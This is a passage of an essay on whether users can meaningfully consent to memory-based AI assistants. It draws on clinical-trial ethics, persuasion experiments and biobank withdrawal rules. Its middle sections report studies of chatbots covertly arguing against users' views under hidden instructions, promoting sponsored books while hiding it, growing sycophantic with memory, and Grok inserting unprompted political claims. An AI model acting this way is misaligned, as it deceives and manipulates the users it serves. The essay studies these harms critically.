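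She could prevent it without giving up memory. ChatGPT's settings have one switch for personalised adverts and another for using past chats and memory to choose them. She can also ask why she is seeing a particular advert, or delete the data OpenAI uses for adverts. OpenAI's help article explains how to turn personalisation off but doesn't say whether the switches are on by default, although its picture of the settings shows both on.

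OpenAI also keeps adverts out of conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, but the help article doesn't mention whether ChatGPT could use a saved note about Joan's poor sleep to select an advert for a different conversation.

OpenAI describes ChatGPT differently to users and advertisers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it promises users that answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), it offers advertisers the chance to be useful in moments that "spur discovery, shape decisions, and lead to purchase". The two statements are consistent, since OpenAI says that adverts run on separate systems from the model, that advertisers cannot change an answer, and that every advert is labelled. But a user who reads only the first would have little reason to suspect that her conversations also help a company decide what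 to sell her.

Model training is the secondary use that most resembles medical research. A provider that trains a new model on Joan's conversations uses them to build something better for later users, much as a trial uses its participants' results to improve treatment for later patients. She might be glad to contribute. Training is also the secondary use people are least likely to overlook, since most people Malki and colleagues surveyed had already heard of it.

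The third possible use, keeping people on the service, is much harder to document. A provider can gain when a user keeps coming back, whether she pays for a subscription or sees adverts. OpenAI says in its advertising principles that it does not optimise for time spent. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, argue that chatbots in general are built to keep people talking, with an agreeable tone, constant availability and a question at the end of each answer.

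Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, and some had noticed the pattern. One had told a chatbot to stop asking questions, and it replied by promising not to bother them, so it still had the last word. Interviews like these are good evidence of what the chatbots did and how users felt about it, but they can't show what the companies intended. Closing questions might also result from training a model on answers that users rate highly.

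Answers that please a user can fail to serve her interests, even if nobody is trying to sell her anything. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT after users complained that it agreed with them too readily. The company admitted that it had not treated this problem as a reason to delay the launch.

### Chatbots that resemble therapists

In *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023) apply the medical term "therapeutic misconception" to chatbots, arguing that apps offering mental health support produce it in their users. They illustrate this with an invented patient named Jane, who has depression and anxiety and travels two hours to see her therapist. After Jane loses her job, the therapist suggests a chatbot that costs $10 a month. The chatbot would ask about her mood each day, offer exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and send the therapist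 a weekly report.

Jane improves for a while and tells the chatbot things she never told her therapist. When a new job brings back her symptoms, she mentions suicidal thoughts. The chatbot offers exercises, reading and telephone helplines, and it alerts her therapist, who calls. Jane is disappointed that the chatbot couldn't give her the care she needed. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon conclude that she had a therapeutic misconception, because she expected the chatbot to do what her therapist did.

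They suggest four ways this can happen. Companies may advertise an app in language borrowed from therapy, users may form a bond with it, the system may work badly for groups that its training data left out, and it may make people feel they are managing alone when they need help. Their best evidence is about advertising. They found that the website of Woebot, one of these apps, warned that the app should not replace clinical care, but also made claims about a "therapeutic bond" and about providing support when traditional care wasn't available.

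Jane overestimated what the chatbot could do in a crisis, which is closer to a misestimation than to the mistake from 1982. She was right that the chatbot was there to help with her care, whereas the psychiatric patients were wrong about whether the activity was organised around their care.

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon come closer to the original idea in two passing remarks. They suggest that Jane's therapist might have had other reasons to recommend the chatbot, such as seeing more patients and earning more. They also warn that people who trust an app may overlook the company's commercial interests, including selling their data or using it to train other systems. A user who tells an app about her suicidal thoughts because she believes it serves no interest except her recovery would make nearly the same mistake as the patient who expected a doctor to choose her drug.

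The argument rests on an invented case and the companies' own advertising, so it shows how the mistake could happen but not how often it does. The idea is also not widely discussed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles, and two of the 32 purely conceptual ones mentioned therapeutic misconception. Diel and colleagues define it as overestimating what a chatbot can do and underestimating its limits. By that definition, someone who fully understood the company's commercial motives could still have the misconception.

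### Does the parallel hold?

Personalisation makes it easier, in one way, to mistake the assistant's purpose. Joan correctly believes that the assistant fits its answers to her, since it gave her a timetable that leaves her mornings free. Her mistake, if she makes one, is to conclude that a system so closely fitted to her must work for her alone. Her daily experience of the assistant seems to confirm this assumption. By contrast, a trial participant who wrongly believes that doctors fitted her randomised treatment to her needs might start to doubt that belief if she learned that a computer had picked it.

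On the other hand, people know that companies want their money, and that a shoe shop measures their feet to sell them shoes. Patients have some reason to be less suspicious of a doctor, who has a professional duty to put them first and did so until the trial. Joan never had such a relationship with a software company, so she has less trust to carry over.

Several of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed recognised that chatbot companies have their own interests. One said that companies want more engagement and that people stay much longer when they are chatting. Another reasoned that since companies would use her data anyway, she might as well get something out of it. Some kept using the chatbot because they couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends. A clearer account of the company's motives would have told these users little they didn't know, so if their consent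 was defective, it was because they lacked a good alternative.

But the patients in 1982 also knew in general how trials worked. Their mistake appeared when they talked about their own treatment. Similarly, a user might agree that technology companies make money from data and never connect this with the note about her brother's debts. Asking her whether she expects anyone to use that note for anything except answering her would reveal more.

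Vecchione and colleagues' interviews suggest that some people do make the connection. Others shared diagnoses and details of trauma because the chatbot felt private, and wrongly expected the confidentiality a therapist owes a patient. The 18 participants had volunteered for a long study about using chatbots for emotional support, so they had probably thought about it more than most people. The interviews cannot show how common either attitude is.

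Misjudging whose interests the assistant serves may do users little harm, since the assistant does help them. A patient who forgets that her doctor earns a salary hasn't misunderstood her treatment. A second purpose becomes a problem when it changes something the person would care about. The research purpose of a clinical trial plainly does this, because the trial fixes the patient's dose and assigns her treatment by chance.

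For assistants, the answer depends on the second purpose. Training a future model doesn't change today's answers, but Joan might object to the loss of privacy. Adverts don't change the answers either if OpenAI's separation works as described, though she might have told the assistant less if she had known about them. If a provider adjusted its model to keep her coming back, that would change the advice itself, much as a trial's rules change a patient's care. This case would be the closest parallel with medicine, and it is the one for which outsiders have the least evidence.

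None of the studies cited here used anything like the ten-item scale to measure this mistake in users of assistants. Monteiro and colleagues asked people how comfortable they were with the system's inferences. Malki and colleagues asked whether people had heard of certain practices, but a person can know about a practice and still assume that it happens only to others.

A scale for assistants would need items about the user's own data. The Finnish results show that it should also ask what users believe rather than why they use the assistant, count "cannot say" answers separately, and not force users to choose one main purpose for a service that has several.

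Scoring the answers would be harder than in medicine, because the correct answer depends on each user's plan, settings and country, which a researcher would have to check first. The statement "The assistant does not use what it remembers about me to choose adverts" is true for someone who pays for ChatGPT Plus, but false for a free user in the United States with ad personalisation on. In October 2026 it was also true for a free user in Germany.

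The right answer can also change after a user has agreed. Someone in the United States who turned on ChatGPT's memory in 2025 and believed that it had nothing to do with adverts was right, because ChatGPT had no adverts then. From February 2026, she was wrong if she was on the free plan with ad personalisation on. OpenAI says that people eligible for adverts see clear information about them in the product, so she may have noticed the change. But if she closed that message as quickly as most people close such messages, she would have kept her outdated belief. In the EU, under the policy that Cornelißen describes, OpenAI would need her consent before using her earlier chats to personalise adverts.

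## Can people consent to having their own thinking influenced?

Even if Joan knew and approved of everything her provider does with her data, the assistant's answers could still change what she believes and wants. She would then use those changed beliefs and wants to decide whether she was still happy with the assistant. A patient who agrees to a blood test doesn't have this problem, because having blood taken doesn't change her opinion of blood tests. How serious the problem is for Joan depends partly on how far an assistant can change a person's mind.

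### How far opinions move

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a partner who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

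Compared with that neutral chat, ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved it by 8.3 points, on issues they had chosen and researched beforehand. The AI systems moved it by about 14 points. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, and 24% to 34% did after talking to a human.

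The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much opinions changed, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones.

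Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. So a person can change her mind because of false claims and believe that good evidence persuaded her.

Most of the change had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

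In these experiments, researchers instructed the AI to persuade and paid people to talk to it about politics. Ordinary use is different, but a provider can change an assistant's instructions at any time. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed quickly, but they might have missed a subtler change.

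*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler change. The researchers built their own assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. They gave one group's assistant a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other users kept the unmodified assistant for eight weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

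The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote about 1 percentage point towards the assistant's side, too little to distinguish from no effect, while one open conversation moved it 21 points. On a three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

The assistant seldom made the covert argument. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations towards economics. When the assistant did raise the subject, it usually wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but their views moved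 no further. The treated users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it.

This is reassuring about a company that secretly wants to promote a political cause, but less reassuring for Joan. The assistant in the experiment had to wait for a subject that users rarely mentioned, while Joan brings up her sleep, her brother and her manager herself. A smaller test from the same project is closer to her situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Half got a version instructed to present social media favourably, and the rest got a balanced version. The difference in attitudes afterwards was about five times the covert effect on basic income, and more than half of it remained three weeks later.

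Assistants can steer purchases too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which they had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22% picked one, compared with 61% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing, 41% picked one, and only about 15% of people noticed any bias.

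### What memory adds

There is only weak evidence that an assistant with a profile of Joan could persuade her more easily than one without. In three experiments with nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that training a model to persuade, or giving it better instructions, increased its persuasiveness more than personalisation did. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that donation appeals tailored to the reader raised more than general ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse than general ones in both studies, so a mistaken profile may make an assistant less persuasive.

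In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with an assistant every day for five days. The assistant knew nothing about some people, remembered its previous conversations with others, and had a profile of the rest drawn from a long questionnaire. Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the assistant or accept more of its impossible suggestions. On the first day, people with a personalised assistant were less willing to take its advice, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous. Among people whose assistant remembered previous conversations, the rate at which they revealed personal details grew faster, though they did not report sharing more.

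An assistant might one day use people's physical reactions, as well as words, to influence them. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets and had a chatbot argue against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the headset passed their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot. Before participants knew this, they rated the chatbot with the data 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the one without. Over the whole study, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. The sample is tiny, and the chatbot with the data was also told to work out the person's state and adapt its tone, which may have mattered more than the data itself.

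The evidence that memory increases flattery is stronger. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 American students for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). They then gave five models a memory profile of each student, asked for advice on personal dilemmas, and checked whether the answers found any fault with the person asking. Three of the models became more agreeable, with the largest increase, 45%, in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two, including GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, did not change significantly, so memory doesn't always have this effect.

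Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked for the cause. They generated conversations in which a user held a mistaken belief, stored them with three commercial memory products, and then asked a model a question it would get wrong if it relied on that belief. They counted how often the model answered correctly without any history but repeated the user's mistake with it.

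| What GPT-5.2 received about the earlier conversation | Adopted the mistake, moral questions | Adopted the mistake, science questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The notes did more harm than the whole conversation because the software, when shortening the conversation, tended to keep the user's claims and drop the assistant's objections. When the user had accepted the correction during the conversation, the rate for Mem0 on moral questions fell to about 7%. The notes also kept accurate beliefs, which often led a model to correct an answer it had previously got wrong.

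The test used artificial conversations and did not include the memory systems of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, and the researchers work for Writer, which sells AI to businesses. The mechanism is still plausible. Suppose Joan writes that her manager is out to get her, and the assistant suggests that the manager may simply be overworked. If the software keeps the note "User's manager treats her unfairly", her next conversation about work starts from her accusation without the assistant's reply.

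An assistant can flatter users by validating their feelings or by agreeing with them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports tests of nine models in which personalisation made most of them more emotionally validating. It did not consistently make them accept the user's account of the problem, and on open-ended requests for advice the models accepted it less often. On this evidence, a profile makes an assistant's tone warmer more reliably than it makes its advice worse.

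For some users, the tone alone may do harm. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe a loop in which a person's belief shapes the chatbot's answer, the answer strengthens the belief, and the person brings the stronger belief to the next conversation. They expect people who are isolated or mentally ill to be most at risk. To test the idea, they had one copy of a language model play a suspicious employee and another play a chatbot, and over 300 simulated conversations each side's paranoia increased the other's. This shows something about how the model responds, but a real employee might have ended the conversation.

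### What happens when people know

People can give informed consent to influence only if they know about it, and experiments show that knowing changes how much they are influenced. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy and conceal this aim. Some people saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, some saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, and some saw neither. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models' answers may be selective. Salvi and colleagues gave one group of book buyers a warning and labeled the promoted titles "Sponsored".

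| What people learned | Effect without it | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|
| That they were talking to an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| That it was an AI, its aim and its instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| That models can be prompted to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | 8.4 points on average | About half as much |
| That the chatbot would promote some books, and which ones (Salvi and colleagues) | 61% chose a sponsored book | 56% chose one |

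The "AI" label probably failed because at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, already knew that they had talked to a chatbot. Knowing what the chatbot was trying to do made people more critical of it and made them argue back more. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a general warning did roughly as well as one that also revealed which way the chatbot would argue.

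The change among the book buyers was small and not statistically significant, which is harder to explain. People may resist an argument against their politics more readily than a recommendation for a novel, particularly if they have no firm view about which novel they want.

Warnings have two drawbacks as a basis for consent. They weaken good arguments as well as bad ones, because someone who has just read that the chatbot may be selective has reason to doubt its true claims. Orchinik and Rand themselves call for ways to make people more discerning. These warnings also all describe a chatbot that someone has given an aim. As far as Joan or anyone outside the company knows, nobody has instructed her assistant to change her mind about anything. If its tone and its choice of what to mention influence her anyway, the provider has no such instructions to show her.

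### Joan in March and Joan in December

Suppose that in March Joan believes she ought to keep lending money to her brother. Over the next nine months she asks the assistant for help with replying to his messages, her budget and her sleep. The assistant is sympathetic, remembers that his debts worry her and that she wakes at 3 a.m., and often reminds her to look after herself. By December she has stopped lending him money, sees him less, and thinks she was right to do so.

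Joan may well have been right. No single answer was false or pushy, and a good friend might have given the same advice. But it isn't clear whether her view in March or her view in December should settle whether she consented to this change. She gave permission in March, before she had changed her mind. In December she could withdraw it, but she doesn't want to, because the change has removed her reason to object. Whether she could undo the change if she did object is a separate question.

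Akbulut and colleagues saw a small example of this. After five days of conversations, participants in all three groups thought it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with an AI than they had before. This attitude changed more than the other three attitudes to chatbots that they measured before and after. Using the assistant had made people more accepting of the sharing it requires, though part of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice, since every group talked to an AI.

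The philosopher L. A. Paul examines such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that the usual way of making an important decision, imagining each outcome and choosing the one you prefer, fails when an experience would both teach you something you couldn't know without it and change what you care about. Her main example is having a first child. She also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but a human can't tell whether their enthusiasm is a good reason to become one or just an effect of the change.

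Paul thinks a person can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life and its new preferences would be like. Someone can decide to become a parent this way, but Joan did not choose this way when she accepted an offer of more useful answers while writing a letter. Nobody suggested that her feelings about her family were involved.

Joan's change is also milder than Paul's cases. In March she could easily have imagined lending her brother less money, so Paul's point about unimaginable experiences hardly applies to her. The point about changing preferences does apply, because the outcome will have shaped the preferences she judges it by. Someone could ask for Joan's approval before the influence, after it, or after it with everything explained.

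### Approval beforehand

If a provider asked Joan in advance whether its assistant could change her mind about lending money to her brother, she would probably refuse. She would also be refusing any good argument on the subject. A person who accepted only conclusions she had already approved could never learn that she was wrong.

If the provider asked a user to let the assistant influence her views in general, she would probably agree, because anything she reads might do that. But her permission would cover changes she would hate as well as ones she would welcome. Broad consent to research has the same weakness when nobody limits the research.

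A better question would be whether Joan could consent to the assistant's methods. She might agree to an assistant that gives her facts and reasons, tells her when it disagrees, and never favours an advertiser. She could understand that agreement and still reach conclusions she didn't expect. But she couldn't easily tell whether the assistant was keeping to it. "You have already done a lot for him" might be a fair comment on nine months of loans, or a phrase the model produces for every tired person who mentions a relative.

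Medicine has dealt with both parts of this problem, agreeing to a change in oneself and agreeing not to know everything. The first comes up with psilocybin, the hallucinogen in certain mushrooms, which researchers are testing as a treatment for depression. In 2011 Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths reported that people who had a mystical experience on a high dose became more open to new ideas and experiences, and were still more open than before over a year later. A patient who wants relief from depression may therefore come out of treatment with a somewhat different personality.

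William Smith and Dominic Sisti argue in *Ethics and ego dissolution* (2021) that doctors should obtain fuller consent for this treatment, covering possible lasting changes in personality and values as well as the usual side effects. Words cannot convey what the experience is like, but a doctor can describe the changes other patients have reported, and the patient can decide whether to risk changing in those ways. This answers part of Paul's challenge, because the patient can rely on what happened to others and does not have to imagine the experience from the inside.

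Joan's provider could try the same thing, but it would have little to tell her. The experiments described here lasted eight weeks at most, and none measured how a year with an assistant that remembers its user affects that user's attitudes. Psilocybin also has the advantage of being taken on a particular day. Staff prepare the patient, stay with her while the drug lasts, and talk with her afterwards about what it did. If her thinking later changes, she knows where to look for the cause. Joan's change of mind happened over dozens of conversations, most of which were about something else.

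People who join placebo studies sometimes agree not to be told everything. A study of how people respond to a dummy painkiller would fail if the researchers told them it was a dummy. *Deception in the Pursuit of Science* (2004), by the bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller, proposes a solution called authorised deception. Before people enrol, researchers tell them that the description of the study is inaccurate in some respect, that the inaccuracy is necessary, and that they will hear the truth at the end. Anyone can then decline. The researchers must not hide anything that would affect a person's willingness to take part, such as a serious risk.

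The procedure does not have to spoil the research. Andrea Martin and Joel Katz reported in 2010 that telling volunteers about the deception in advance did not reduce the placebo effect in a pain experiment. Velez and colleagues did something slightly similar. Their consent form mentioned that participants might encounter persuasive information, but did not reveal the subject or that the assistant would argue against their own view.

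A person can give real consent to an influence without knowing its content if protections make it reasonable to agree. In a study that uses deception, an ethics committee knows what the participant does not and has judged that the hidden part will not harm her. The deception has a limited purpose, and someone will explain it to her on a known date. A user who accepted terms that said "this assistant may influence you in ways we do not describe" would have none of these protections.

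### Approval afterwards

In December Joan is glad of the influence. People often justify influence by this kind of later approval, especially when it is influence over children. Many adults, for example, are grateful that somebody made them practise the piano. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin wrote in *Paternalism* (1972) that a parent's restrictions are a kind of wager that the child will later see the sense of them.

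Successful influence tends to produce approval whether or not the influence was good. People who join a cult, for example, are usually pleased to have joined. If the assistant had nudged Joan towards the opposite conclusion, that family comes first and she should lend her brother more, she might have been just as sincerely content in December.

Flattery makes users' approval a worse guide to whether an influence is acceptable, because it raises approval directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed personal conflicts with an AI. Those whose AI took their side rated its answers about 9% higher in quality than the other participants rated theirs. The flattering AI also left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the quarrel. A provider that used these ratings to judge whether the influence was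 acceptable would have preferred the flattering AI despite these effects.

Approval afterwards is still some evidence in the assistant's favour, since Joan might have been unhappy in December. An influence that a person later regrets has failed by her own standards, even though it had every chance to shape them. Her regret would therefore be stronger evidence against the assistant than her satisfaction is for it. But a provider sees satisfaction far more often, through ratings and renewed subscriptions.

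### Approval after full disclosure

Suppose that in December somebody shows Joan how the change happened. She sees the notes the assistant kept, the instructions it followed, and the answers it gave to a user who asked the same question but had no profile. If she still approves, her approval is worth more than before, because nothing is hidden from her.

This test fits an influential account of what is wrong with manipulation. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as covertly influencing a person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Persuasion gives her reasons she can weigh, and coercion removes her other options, so in both cases she knows what is happening. A manipulated person believes she decided for herself. If manipulation is wrong because it is hidden, revealing the influence and asking her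 again seems like the right remedy.

Salvi and colleagues let people who had chosen a book keep it or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and what the chatbot had been doing, and let everyone choose again. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points.

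Most of the people who had kept a book therefore stood by their choice. They may have found a book they really wanted to read. Or the chatbot may have made them want it, and learning how it had done so did not make them want it less, since knowing the cause of a desire doesn't always remove it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and Joan couldn't settle the same question by examining her own feelings about her brother.

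Disclosure can also make people overcorrect. Salvi and colleagues warned some participants from the beginning and showed them "Sponsored" labels, yet these participants gave up their books after the explanation at the same rate as people who had known nothing. They had learned little from the explanation, so some of them may simply have resented being steered. Joan might likewise go back to lending money she can't afford to lend, to prove that the assistant doesn't control her.

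People can change their opinion of a persuader without changing their opinions on the subject. In Wei and colleagues' study, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after they learned about the headset's sensors, but there was no sign that it changed their views any less. The explanation always came between the earlier and later conversations, so tiredness or familiarity may account for the lower ratings. Joan might nonetheless come to distrust the assistant and still keep the beliefs it helped give her.

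The test also has a practical problem, because full disclosure may be impossible. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, a single paragraph caused the influence, and they could have disclosed it in full. Nobody wrote a paragraph telling the assistant what to say about Joan's brother. If it leaned towards telling her to look after herself, that came from the way its maker trained it, combined with notes about her sleep. Dohnány and colleagues point out that developers cannot directly read what a model has learned, or test how it will respond in every situation.

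Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, so what happened to Joan may not count as manipulation under their definition. A model that flatters because people rated flattering answers highly has no plan to influence her, and its maker may regard the flattery as a fault. A law that banned only deliberate manipulation might not cover her case either, even though her view of her brother has changed as much as if somebody had intended it.

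### Teachers, friends and books

Teachers, friends and books constantly change people's minds, and nobody asks for specific consent. A history teacher hopes her pupils will leave the room thinking differently. A friend who says "you can't go on lending him money" wants to influence the listener and doesn't ask permission first. If influence alone required consent, people would be doing each other minor wrongs throughout ordinary conversation.

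The size of an AI's influence doesn't justify distinguishing it from human influence. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI was no more persuasive than trained debaters once it had to write at their speed, and they note that their human persuaders were strangers to the participants. A friend whom Joan has trusted for twenty years may well influence her more than any assistant. Being persuaded by a large amount of information is also not obviously bad, provided the information is true.

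Influence as such doesn't need permission, but people accept it from friends, teachers and books partly because they can judge where it comes from. Joan knows that her oldest friend still resents her brother, so she discounts the friend's advice about him. She can't do the same with an assistant that has a detailed profile of her, because she knows very little about what shapes its answers.

Every reader of a book gets the same text. Reviewers can criticise it, and a reader who finds it convincing can look up their criticisms. The assistant writes its answers for Joan alone, so nobody else has read them, and a neighbour who asks the same question gets a different reply. A teacher also adapts to her pupils, but she follows a curriculum, answers to a head teacher and teaches in front of a whole class, and her pupils go home to parents who may disagree with her.

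Joan's friends are also harder to consult than the assistant. They get tired of the subject, sometimes take her brother's side, or ask when she last rang him. She has several friends, and they don't agree with one another. The assistant is available at three in the morning and doesn't get bored. If its notes include her complaints but leave out the replies, it may be the least likely of her advisers to bring up the other side.

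These are differences of degree, and some human influence has the same problems. A salesman who poses as a neighbour, or a recruiter who studies a lonely student before befriending him, also knows much more about the other person than he reveals about himself. A friend might ask for the same things, but people object to both the salesman and the recruiter because the target can't see whose purpose the influence serves, and nobody else is in a position to notice.

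If that is the objection, Joan doesn't need to consent to each thing the assistant says about her brother, any more than she would with a friend. An explanation of how worry disturbs sleep can change her mind without wronging her. She could meaningfully agree to limits on how the assistant may influence her, such as no concealed sponsor and no praise that it would not give to someone else with the same case. She couldn't tell from her own satisfaction whether the assistant had kept to those limits, so the agreement is only worth much if someone else can check.

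## Can users take their consent back?

If Joan came to distrust her assistant, she could try to take her consent back, as a patient in a drug trial does by refusing the next dose. But her provider already holds nine months of her conversations, and she would also have to consider what happens to those. Biobanks have dealt with the same problem for years, because they keep people's samples and health records and supply them to researchers the donors never meet.

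### What a participant can take back

The judges at Nuremberg let subjects end an experiment only when continuing seemed impossible to them. Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of withdrawal*, trace how later rules widened this into a right to leave at any time without reprisal. Under a 2003 UNESCO declaration, which went furthest, researchers should handle the data and samples of people who withdraw as those people wish.

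The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences writes ethical guidelines for researchers worldwide. Under its 2009 guidelines for epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, researchers must stop collecting new data about someone who withdraws. They may keep the data they already have if they said at the start that they would.

UK Biobank lets its volunteers choose how far to withdraw. Melham and colleagues describe three levels, which the Swedish biobank LifeGene also used.

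| Level | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Letters, calls and invitations | Use of existing samples and information, and collection of new information from medical records |
| No further access | Contact and the collection of new information | Use of the samples and information the biobank already holds |
| No further use | All of the above and all new research; the biobank destroys the samples | Finished analyses, a record for auditors, and any sample remnants the biobank cannot trace |

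A person who chooses "no further contact" may think she has left, but researchers will go on receiving new entries from her medical records. Because she will hear nothing more, she will notice less of what happens to her data than she did before she withdrew.

Even "no further use" does not apply to research that is already complete. Researchers copy data, merge it with other people's and publish totals from which nobody can identify one person's contribution. Other scientists may need the original data to check the results, so biobanks keep an archive.

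Another reason to leave published results alone is that correcting them can reveal the data a person withdrew. Suppose a study of 100,000 people publishes an average blood pressure of 130.0005, and then a participant whose reading was 180 withdraws. Without her, the average is exactly 130. The correction is too small to matter to anyone, but a reader with both figures could multiply each average by the number of people it covers and subtract one total from the other to get 180. Real studies round their averages, which protects her, but rounding also means that removing her reading wouldn't change the published average.

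Participants who withdraw from a biobank can therefore only forbid new uses. Melham and colleagues argue that participants should hear about this limit before they join, since people who expect they can take everything back have misunderstood what they are agreeing to.

### How many people withdraw

Few participants withdraw, and fewer still ask for deletion. In *Managing withdrawals and exclusions of study participants in COVID-19-research by NUKLEUS*, Valentin, Rau and colleagues (2025) counted withdrawals from three German studies up to September 2024. Of 6,996 adult participants, 234 (3.3%) had withdrawn. Only 52 had asked the researchers to delete all their data and destroy their samples, and another three had their names and other identifying details deleted. The remaining 179 stopped giving samples, and most also refused further contact, but they let the researchers keep the data and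 samples they already had.

The Newcastle 85+ study followed people in north-east England who were born in 1921. *Engaging the oldest old in research* (Davies, Collerton and colleagues, 2010) reports that after 18 months, 88 of 854 participants had withdrawn but let the researchers keep using their data, and two had asked the researchers to destroy theirs.

These figures depend partly on what the researchers offered. Valentin and colleagues designed the German options to keep as much data as possible when someone withdrew, and participants usually heard about the options from the study's own staff. The options suit someone who only wants the phone calls to stop. They are less fair to someone who ticked a separate box allowing researchers to send her data abroad and has since changed her mind, because she must either accept the transfers or leave the study and have all her data deleted.

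The withdrawal counts also omit people who stop turning up. The German researchers record them as "lost to follow-up" and keep their data in the study. In the cohort of people who joined months after their infection, only one of 3,633 participants withdrew. Valentin and colleagues suggest that these people were more willing to continue because they were no longer ill. But participants in this cohort could not end contact without asking for at least some of their data to be deleted, and ignoring the invitations was easier.

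### Why people leave or stay

Many people leave studies for reasons unrelated to their data. *Cohort retention in a pandemic response study* reports why British health service staff left a study of COVID-19 immunity. Workload was the most common reason, accounting for about 36% of withdrawals among those who had signed up for one year and 41% among those who had signed up for two. Moving to another site or leaving the health service came next.

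People asked to imagine leaving give different reasons. Broekstra, Aris-Meijer and colleagues (2021), in *Motives for withdrawal of participation in biobanking*, asked 2,615 participants in the Dutch biobank Lifelines what would make them withdraw. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the biobank becoming a for-profit organisation highest (3.98), followed by its working with companies (3.91). The time that participation took scored 3.48. Everyone who answered was still taking part, and only 22% of those invited replied, so the answers may not predict who will actually leave.

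The Norwegian biobank HUNT offers a rare chance to compare people who withdrew with people who stayed. HUNT had collected blood from about 65,000 people in the 1990s. In 2002 it wrote to them about using the samples for genetic research, reminded them that they could withdraw, and counted anyone who didn't reply as agreeing. *If you give them your little finger* (Ursin, Ytterhus and colleagues, 2020) reports that 1,187 people (1.9%) withdrew.

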